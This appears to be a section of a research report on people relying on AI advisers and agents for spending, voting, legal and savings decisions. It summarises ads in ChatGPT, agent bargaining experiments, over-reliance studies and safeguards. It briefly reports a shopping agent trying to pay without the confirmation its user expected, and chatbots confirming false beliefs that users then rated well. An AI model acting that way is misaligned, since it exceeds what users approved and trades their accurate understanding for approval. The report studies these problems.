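ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October 2026 the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In August, OpenAI said its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

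An outside audit supports part of OpenAI's promise. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, which were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. That separation doesn't rule out a slant in the answers. The audit also found that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. Lurie and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim that OpenAI targets poorer people.

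Ads and advice may not stay as separate as they are now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in October that it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. Reuters adds that OpenAI had begun testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers the month before. A sponsored agent that talks to customers would be closer to the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment than to a labelled box below an answer. Maier and colleagues note that Google also put ads into its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025.

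OpenAI has also asked users for much more financial information. Since 15 May 2026, American subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan have been able to link their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask ChatGPT about those accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* explains that the link runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and covers bank accounts, credit cards, investments and loans. The newsletter Savvy Monk notes that ChatGPT can't see full account numbers or move money, and that users can disconnect an account at any time.

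The bank link launched on the Pro plan, which has no ads. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to extend it to Plus and eventually to free users, who do see ads. Data from linked accounts could improve the advice, but it would also be valuable to lenders looking for people who are short of cash. OpenAI's advertising announcement lists what shapes an ad, but it predates the bank link and doesn't mention bank data, so it doesn't settle whether a user's balance could affect the ads they see.

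### When agents bargain with each other

An agent that works only for its user can still lose the user money if it bargains badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, who each got $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals in the company's Slack channels without checking back with anyone.

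Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Employees didn't know about this difference, or which version was real, until they had answered a survey. In the real version, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

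Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could compare the price of the same item under different models. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 13% and 12%. One person's folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

If the model made no difference, a gap as large as the sellers' would appear by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.030), and one as large as the buyers' about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Opus users also completed about two more deals each (p = 0.001). Items were nearly 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). The price estimates use only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining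 skill if it was also better at finding promising partners.

The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the 5% significance threshold. Most people would also call a price fair if it was $2.50 worse than a better agent could have got.

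Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable benefit. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with, and buyers who did so paid no less. Better instructions may therefore not make up for having a weaker agent, although Anthropic cites another study in which prompting did affect the results.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded small items with colleagues and spent money their employer had given them. One asked Claude not to come across as a haggler. Nobody was trying to exploit anyone, as a business might when its agent negotiates with a customer's. It isn't clear whether a gap of 12% or 13% would persist for a used car or a loan, where the other side is a professional and market prices are easier to look up. If it did, a buyer with the weaker agent would overpay by about $1,000 on an $8,000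 car and might well be satisfied with the deal.

### Agents that can spend

Consumer agents with access to real money are already on sale. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), a Dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI says the latest version asks less often for permission the user has already given but still checks with the user before "important actions". The user therefore depends on the Dot to recognise which actions are important.

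Buying requires a further permission. On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for a limited number of American Pro subscribers. Perez, in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, describes the process:

1. The user stores a payment card once and asks the dot to find something.
2. The dot chooses items and fills the basket.
3. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or a face scan.
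4. The wallet pays with a token, a substitute for the card number, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real one. The dot does give the shop the user's address and contact details.

Muse, the agent from Facebook's owner Meta, asks for similar approval, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Muse has more than 10 million users and shopping has become one of its main uses, but DoorDash and Uber report few orders from agents, as Perez notes. Amazon, Delta and United Airlines don't let outside agents buy from them. Amazon cited privacy and security when it blocked Muse, while steering customers to its own agent, Alexa, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. An agent that can't use Amazon, the largest online shop, may miss the lowest price even if it is designed to serve only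 its user.

OpenAI takes no cut of purchases so far, so it has one less reason to steer them. Engadget expects it to start taking one. OpenAI would then earn more when a dot spends more, much like a human adviser on commission.

Advertisers can also pay to reach an agent through the tools it uses. Many agents get prices and product lists from outside servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open servers of this kind in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Any label goes to the model, not the user, and the model may leave it out of its answer.

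### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The approval step can catch only mistakes the user can see on the checkout screen. In Project Deal, which had no such step, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would have caught that mistake at checkout, but the screen wouldn't have shown him whether the same item was cheaper elsewhere or whether a shop had paid to appear first in the dot's results.

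The main protection against a purchase that the user never approved is that card companies normally refund spending the cardholder didn't authorise. But it can be hard to say what a person has authorised an agent to do. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* described a case in September 2025. Amanda Williamson of the consulting firm Deloitte asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova and assumed it would check with her before paying. It tried to pay without checking, using the card details saved on a supermarket's website, and the purchase failed only because the card was out of date. She had asked for the ingredients but hadn't approved the payment. Visa said its existing rules on disputes and liability applied, but the article said a test case might be needed to clarify them.

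ChatGPT Wallet reduces this uncertainty by recording each approval. Perez reports that users keep their card's usual right to dispute a transaction, so someone whose goods never arrive should be no worse off than if they had placed the order themselves. But the record would also make it harder to argue that a purchase was unauthorised, so a user who approves the wrong item will probably bear the loss if the shop won't take it back.

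OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve whole categories of purchases in advance, which would save them time, but they would no longer check each basket. Suppose a woman allows her dot $400 a month for groceries, and it spends $390 on brands that cost $60 more than the ones she would have chosen. She loses $720 over a year, but she has no unauthorised payment to dispute because every purchase is within her limit. Haiku got $27 less for the folding bike than Opus did, and card rules wouldn't help the seller either, because the seller had allowed the agent to make the deal.

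## What dependence on AI advice means, and what happens when many people share one adviser

Someone who lets an AI agent buy her groceries is not yet dependent on it if she could still do the shopping and spot the agent's mistakes herself. Advice on votes, legal rights and savings could lead to dependence in four ways. People may get less practice at handling these matters themselves, they may lose the skill to check answers, other places to get advice may close, and a system may store so much of their history that it becomes hard to leave. There is some evidence for the first two, nearly all of it from other fields. Support for the other two still comes mostly from reasoning.

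### How reliance could turn into dependence

The clearest evidence on practice comes from arithmetic. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, everyone worked through 11 fraction problems, but only some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The people who had lost GPT-5 solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. The gap was much larger in an earlier trial (57% against 74%), but the researchers had screened out more weak participants from the group without AI in that trial, so the smaller gap is more reliable.

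How people used GPT-5 also seemed to matter. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences could explain the gap.

These trials took about 15 minutes, and participants lost nothing by getting a problem wrong. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that such results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. A longer but in other ways weaker study found that after clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' rate of finding adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19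 doctors and that the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection.

AI can also build skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Wuhan in which dental students used instructional videos for a week, with or without ChatGPT. Those who had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a later test taken without it.

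There seems to be no comparable test on voters, litigants or savers, and the results may not carry over to them. A tenant may dispute a deposit only once in her life, so she has little skill to lose. The more likely problem is that she never acquires any, just as a first-time voter who always asks a chatbot may never learn that the state has an official election site. Skill loss is more plausible in household budgeting, which people do every month, and among the professionals who advise others. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in which AI tools generally improved law students' work on six legal tasks, but some of the strongest students did worse. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". It is a lapse of attention while using AI, and it may or may not lead to a lasting loss of skill.

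Evidence on how well people check AI answers is more limited. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about their problem-solving in three waves. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, and participants became less confident that they could verify its answers, even on simple problems. The paper interprets this as an erosion of skill. But people who have caught an AI in several mistakes might also become less confident, even though they would be better at checking than before.

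Other sources of help could disappear even for people who never use AI. Suppose a council's housing advice line takes 1,000 calls a month, and chatbots take over the 700 easiest. The council sees the drop in calls and closes the line. The other 300 callers, who have the hardest problems, now have nowhere to go. There is little sign of this so far. In the JUSTICE survey, chatbot users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor but more likely to have used an advice charity or a helpline. AI might also keep some help desks open by making them cheaper to run. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

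An AI adviser becomes harder to leave as it stores more information about its user. A chatbot with a record of a man's debts, his divorce and last year's tax problem can give him better advice than a new one that has to ask about all of them. He might therefore stay with it even if a rival is more accurate or would serve his interests better. ChatGPT can already use past conversations and read linked bank accounts, but nobody seems to have measured how much this discourages people from switching.

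### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

People can lose by ignoring good AI advice as well as by following bad advice, so using AI less would not necessarily help them. Researchers therefore study appropriate reliance, which means telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

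In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer. The other, for questions with a numerical answer, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

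If a saver planned to put 40% in stocks, the AI advised 80% and she settled on 60%, the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Neither measure shows whether she was right to move. To judge that, researchers need to know the correct answer. They can then sort the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
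| Person switched to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on AI | Over-reliance |
| Person kept their own answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on decision-making with AI in general, shows how these outcomes can combine. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one. This was because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants could tell the two apart a little, since they overrode about 28% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones, but they still accepted 61% of the wrong answers.

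People relied on the AI appropriately in about 64% of trials. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 75%. Explanations and more detailed displays raised the rate of appropriate reliance from about 62% to 67%, but only because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes. Blindly following a good adviser can therefore give the best score on average. But that average treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a tenant whose chatbot is right about nine small matters could still lose her largest claim if it is wrong about the deadline.

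Links to sources seem to help people judge AI answers more than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on answers to general questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

In finance, the experiment with two index funds measures over-reliance unusually cleanly, because each investor had a right choice and far fewer made it when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The legal evidence is more descriptive. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems. It found that they relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and sounded reassuring, and that other Reddit users then pointed out errors. These posters are probably more careful than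 most people who use AI for legal problems, since they let strangers criticise the advice.

Researchers could score advice on voting deadlines in the same way, but not advice on which candidate to choose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Over-reliance on such advice therefore has to mean something else, such as acting on a judgment that isn't really one's own.

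### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in real use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

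They consider a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three categories:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI confirms or encourages false beliefs, for example that the government is persecuting the user.
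- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending messages that the AI scripted word for word.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two categories each had severe cases in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture and less than 1% of those on software development, the most common subject. Action distortion mostly concerned personal relationships, but financial decisions also came up often, and legal matters less often.

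The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of harm from reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and from action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in any of the three categories got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings could therefore reward answers that users would later regret. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during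 training, and found that it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

A separate category in the study, "reliance and dependency", is closer to dependence as defined here. Sharma and colleagues grouped 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of it. Some users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed about message limits or losing a conversation. In about a quarter of these conversations, the user's other sources of support were absent or had broken down. Claude may have been a substitute for support that was already missing, rather than the cause of its loss.

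The study cannot show that Claude made anyone dependent. It looked at single conversations and did not follow people over time, so it couldn't test whether they had lost an ability. It also had no comparison with people who didn't use AI, and it covered only one company's chatbot. The AI classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case classified as moderate would still count as agreement. Among the rated conversations, potentially disempowering ones became more common during 2025. People's use of Claude may have changed, or different people may simply have been giving ratings.

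### When many voters share one adviser

An adviser can improve each person's decision and still make the group's decision worse. The standard way to show this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. It applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

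If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is about 98%. If they all follow an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 80%, because the voters are now all right or all wrong together.

Most of the loss occurs long before everyone follows the adviser:

| Voters who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
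|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

With 30 followers, the majority is almost certain to be right whenever the adviser is. When the adviser is wrong, 51 of the other 71 voters have to be right to outvote its followers. On average only about 43 are, and 51 or more are right less than 3% of the time. The majority's overall chance of being right is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 81%. Meanwhile, the average voter's chance of being right has risen from 60% to 66%.

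In a very large electorate, the change happens at a sharp threshold. Let f be the share of voters who follow the adviser and p the chance that an independent voter is right. When the adviser is wrong, only the independent voters can be right, so the share of correct votes is (1 − f) × p. This falls below half once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is one sixth when p = 0.6. Above the threshold, the majority is right only as often as the adviser is. *Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an equivalent formula for the threshold.

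The threshold falls as voters know less, to 9% at p = 0.55 and about 2% at p = 0.51. Such an influence would also be hard to detect by comparing voters. A formula in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) implies that the correlation between any two votes is only about 0.03 when one sixth of voters follow an adviser no better than themselves.

About 3% of American adults wanted voting suggestions from chatbots in 2026, which is well below one sixth, and they used several different chatbots. But 3% is still above the threshold for an electorate that can barely do better than chance.

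The example also overstates what voters would lose. Their mistakes are not independent now, because they share newspapers, parties and rumours, so no real electorate reaches the 98% benchmark. If a common rumour pushes p below 0.5, a large electorate is almost always wrong, and an adviser that is right 80% of the time would be a great improvement. It would also be a great improvement in an obscure local race where voters are only guessing. A shared adviser does the most harm when voters already know something useful and stop using it.

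Many votes also have no correct answer. Goodin and Spiekermann apply the theorem only to the factual part of a political decision. It could apply to the factual question of whether a housing plan would lower rents, but not to whether lower rents would be worth the loss of a park. The persuasion experiments suggest that an adviser can still push many people's values in the same direction, but the theorem provides no way to judge whether the result is right or wrong.

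One chatbot also doesn't necessarily give everyone the same advice. In the repeated German voting test, Gemini recommended a different party to some voters the second time. Errors that vary from one conversation to the next largely cancel out, as independent voters' errors do, so the danger is in errors that everyone receives, such as Gemini's excess of AfD recommendations. Goodin and Spiekermann note that the influence of equal and opposed opinion leaders also largely cancels out, which is a reason to prefer several competing advisers to one, if their faults differ.

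Merely keeping voters independent isn't a good solution either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. For example, a good newspaper makes its readers better informed but also more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Asking more than one chatbot

Voters might try to protect themselves from wrong answers by asking several chatbots. If three independent chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so when all three agree, they are right more than 98% of the time.

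Real chatbots share training data and search the same web, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Five of six models gave the outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a ballot signature. A voter who picked two of the six at random would have had a two-in-three chance of getting the wrong deadline from both. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that people tend to treat related sources as independent, which makes them overconfident. A voter who got the wrong deadline from two chatbots would probably have felt surer of it than one who asked only one.

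Disagreement among advisers can also mislead people. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. Yet at least two will disagree with the rest about 61% of the time. A user who sees that split may think the question is more open than it is.

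### Savers and litigants who make the same mistake

Savers' choices aren't combined into one result as votes are, so a majority can't cancel out bad advice or be overturned by it. But sharing an adviser still affects how many savers lose money at once. Suppose 1,000 savers each have a 10% chance of getting a recommendation that loses them money. If they have separate advisers, about 100 of them lose money. If they all share one, there is a 90% chance that nobody does and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. Each saver faces the same risk either way, but relatives and public services can help 100 people more easily than 1,000.

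If enough money follows the same advice, it can also push up the price of the recommended assets, and savers may then all try to sell at once. This is conceivable because chatbots kept naming a few large American companies in the tests, though no study cited here shows that chatbots have moved a market. Millions of people already hold similar index funds on the advice of newspapers and employers, but that is much less worrying than if they all held the same few shares.

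Courts may find a shared error easier to deal with than many different ones. If a chatbot tells thousands of tenants to cite a repealed law, a judge who has rejected the argument once can recognise it in the next case. However, tenants with good claims may suffer if judges come to distrust similar-looking arguments. A wrong time limit is worse, because everyone who relied on it may have missed the real deadline by the time the first case reveals the mistake.

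A company can also correct a shared AI adviser for everyone at once, which isn't possible when people get mistaken advice from many different relatives. OpenAI presumably hoped to make this kind of correction when it gave ChatGPT official election data in October 2026.

### Why people already depend on experts, maps and banks

Most people can't diagnose their own illnesses, navigate by the stars or keep their savings safe without a bank, and they are usually better off not having to. Depending on others leaves them time for things they do better or care about more. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

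By that standard, forgetting how to fill in a court form does little harm if a reliable system can do it. Losing the ability to tell whether a candidate shares one's priorities would be more serious. There is some evidence that people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, but also research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

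Dependence on AI could still be riskier than dependence on a doctor or a map, partly because there are so few providers. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to a press report cited by Sharma and colleagues. Many apps also run on the same few models, so there are fewer independent advisers than brands. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, warns that this concentrates power in a small number of unaccountable private companies and that people who hand their judgment to AI may lose civic skills that democracies need. This warning is based on argument rather than measurement. Banking is also concentrated in many countries, so having few providers does not by itself make dependence unacceptable.

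AI advice can also change suddenly. During an audit, Google replaced its election summaries with lists of links without giving users a say. A change of model can matter as much as a change of format. The aggressive and cautious portfolios in the Korean pension experiment came from two different OpenAI models, although Choi and colleagues gave both the same table of products. If a company replaced one such model with the other, savers could take on quite different risks even though nothing had changed in their lives or in the market.

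The most important difference may be that users often can't check the answers. A driver soon notices when a map shows a road that doesn't exist, but a voter may never find out that a chatbot misdescribed a candidate. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier": a chatbot that answers without searching gives the user no source to check, and even one that cites a source may misrepresent it. Patients can't easily check a doctor's judgment either, but they can ask a second doctor, who is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake than a second chatbot that runs on the same model as the first.

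A company can also withdraw its chatbot, make it refuse a subject, limit free messages or raise the price. The closest measurement of a sudden withdrawal is the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, which found a loss of 6 percentage points after 15 minutes of use. The loss after years of use would depend largely on what other help is still available. A tenant whose chatbot stops answering legal questions a week before her deadline may lose only an afternoon if she knows a housing adviser and the advice centre is still open.

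A withdrawal would also affect all of a service's users at the same time. If a widely used chatbot failed on election day, the people who had planned to ask it where to vote would all call the election office instead, which might have enough staff to answer only a fraction of them.

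## Protections that can be built into an AI adviser

Developers can design a chatbot so that its users make fewer serious errors and can get help elsewhere, but they can't prevent every mistake or outage. No single measure deals with all four faults an answer can have. Using checked sources, for example, makes false answers rarer but doesn't help a user who leaves out the most important fact.

### Answering only from vetted sources

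To reduce false answers, a developer can restrict a chatbot to documents that someone has checked. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the approved documents for the passages closest to the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from those passages.

A Stanford-led team built a voter guide this way, using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics. The researchers tested it during the 2024 election in a preregistered experiment, one whose plans they had filed in advance. Of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some used the guide and the rest used whatever election information they preferred. Those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They reported a stronger intention to vote than the comparison group and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. They also felt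 more positive about the other party's supporters, according to the abstract of *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026).

These results are encouraging, but a high rating for accuracy doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since people who need a guide are poorly placed to judge its accuracy. People who say they intend to vote also may not vote. And because people in the comparison group used many different sources, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of Ballotpedia's data.

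In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters the same official text about one of three ballot measures in October 2024. Half read it as a web page, and half questioned a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini and drew only on that text. The chatbot improved accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% and cut the time needed to answer them by 10%. It made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which people could answer from the start of the text. Chatbot users were about half as likely as web page readers to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to look into other ballot measures.

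A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without their guide or chatbot and scored about the same. The chatbot had helped people find answers but not remember more of them. This matters mainly for people who vote from memory rather than filling in a mail ballot with the chatbot open. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Similarly, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports that a chatbot of this kind taught people where parties stood without changing their opinions of them.

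Links to sources are a weaker protection than a vetted collection. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources a model cited and how accurate it was. A study commissioned by The New York Times, cited by States United, found that Google's AI Overviews cited pages that didn't support their claims 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model.

Even a vetted collection goes out of date. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a draft by a subcommittee on AI and people without lawyers, proposes that legal content expire unless someone reviews it again. An expiry date might have kept Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature out of chatbots' answers.

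The Stanford team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant answers questions about the user's own ballot. GlobeNewswire's *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (2026), a press release, says the assistant is free and covers every office from president to local judge. The researchers will test whether it gives voters the knowledge they need and how it compares with the other tools they use. They also plan to compare its accuracy, neutrality and willingness to answer with those of leading general-purpose models in an audit. This would fill the largest gap in the first experiment. But VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director are on the team, so an audit by outsiders would still be useful.

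### Sending people to an official site or a person

A link to the office that sets a rule lets people catch both false and incomplete answers. Chatbots can provide one reliably. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88% of its answers about polling places but in 34% of its answers to other questions. For Google's written summaries, the figures were 100% and 50%. The rates differ because a chatbot can't work out a polling place without the voter's address, so it has to send the voter elsewhere. It could also link to the official site when asked about registration deadlines, which would have let voters catch the wrong dates that Claude gave for Michigan.

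OpenAI now adds official links to ChatGPT's answers about voting, alongside the data from Democracy Works. But a link without an explanation can be unhelpful, as Google's nine-word answers showed.

People with a legal problem may need to talk to a person instead of using a website. The Colorado draft states that "a disclaimer is not an effective referral" and asks developers to connect users to courthouse self-help staff, a legal aid lawyer or a clinic. It also suggests printing referrals to trusted tools on eviction notices and debt collection letters, which reach people when they need help. A referral to a clinic with a two-month waiting list won't help someone whose deadline is next week.

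### Refusing to recommend

A chatbot can be built to refuse to recommend candidates, which prevents it from recommending one for bad reasons. In practice, chatbots sometimes recommend one anyway, and users can switch to a product that doesn't refuse. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that in June 2026 Google's ordinary search page still left out AI answers on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode gave them.

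The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who used Claude in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, where the top two candidates would advance to the general election. Claude first linked to voter guides and described each race. The voter wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. If Bass was already sure of a place, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. (Bass and Raman both advanced.) Her question was partly tactical, and to answer it well a chatbot has to explain who is competing for second place.

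If Claude had refused, she would have lost that explanation as well as the recommendation. Judging by the German experiment, people who know little about politics lose the most from refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, treats some refusals as violations. In one example, a father of two who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the chatbot to change his mind. A flat refusal violates the spec. So does an attack on X tailored to him, because anyone could get such material by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The approved answer gives him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate.

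### Asking for missing facts

A chatbot can better fit its advice to a user's situation by asking questions, which should most help people who don't know which facts matter. The Colorado draft calls for a "fact sufficiency check", in which the system makes sure it has the necessary facts before it answers. It would ask the Glasgow tenant which country the flat is in, when the tenancy ended and whether the landlord lodged the deposit with an approved scheme.

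The best evidence comes from investment advice, where one clarifying question nearly eliminated the effect of a client's mistaken answer about risk. But that client followed a script, and real people may not know the answer to such a question or may give up.

A developer should ask users only for facts that could change the advice, because users may abandon a long list of questions. Asking for less also limits how much sensitive information ends up in a chat log. The Colorado draft warns that a legal tool with a long intake form will lose its users to ChatGPT, however accurate the tool is. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 70% of people if it asks nothing, and to 90% of those who answer ten questions, but 30% of users quit before the end. If the quitters go to a chatbot that asks nothing, 84% of people get the right advice overall (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%). If the quitters do nothing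 instead, only 63% of people get the right advice, which is worse than if the chatbot had asked no questions.

### Admitting doubts and interests

Many of the biased or inaccurate answers in Forum AI's test were stated with misleading confidence, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A specific warning, such as one that a time limit applies only in England, lets users see which sentence to check, unlike a general notice that AI makes mistakes. The Colorado draft calls for such specific warnings, in plain language, when they matter.

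OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false premises. The clarification addresses the fault in GPT-4o's advice about the metal fence.

A model may fail to express doubt because it detects no reason for it, and may also express doubt where none is warranted. De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models in English on misleading claims about elections. Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged answers 22% of the time and Gemini 18%, although a clear denial would have served voters better.

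Disclosing a conflict of interest seems to protect people even less, since disclosure didn't reduce the influence of the bank's chatbot in the fund experiment. Removing the conflict is safer. OpenAI does this for elections by refusing all political ads, so a candidate can't buy an ad beside ChatGPT's answers.

### Several options, or several advisers

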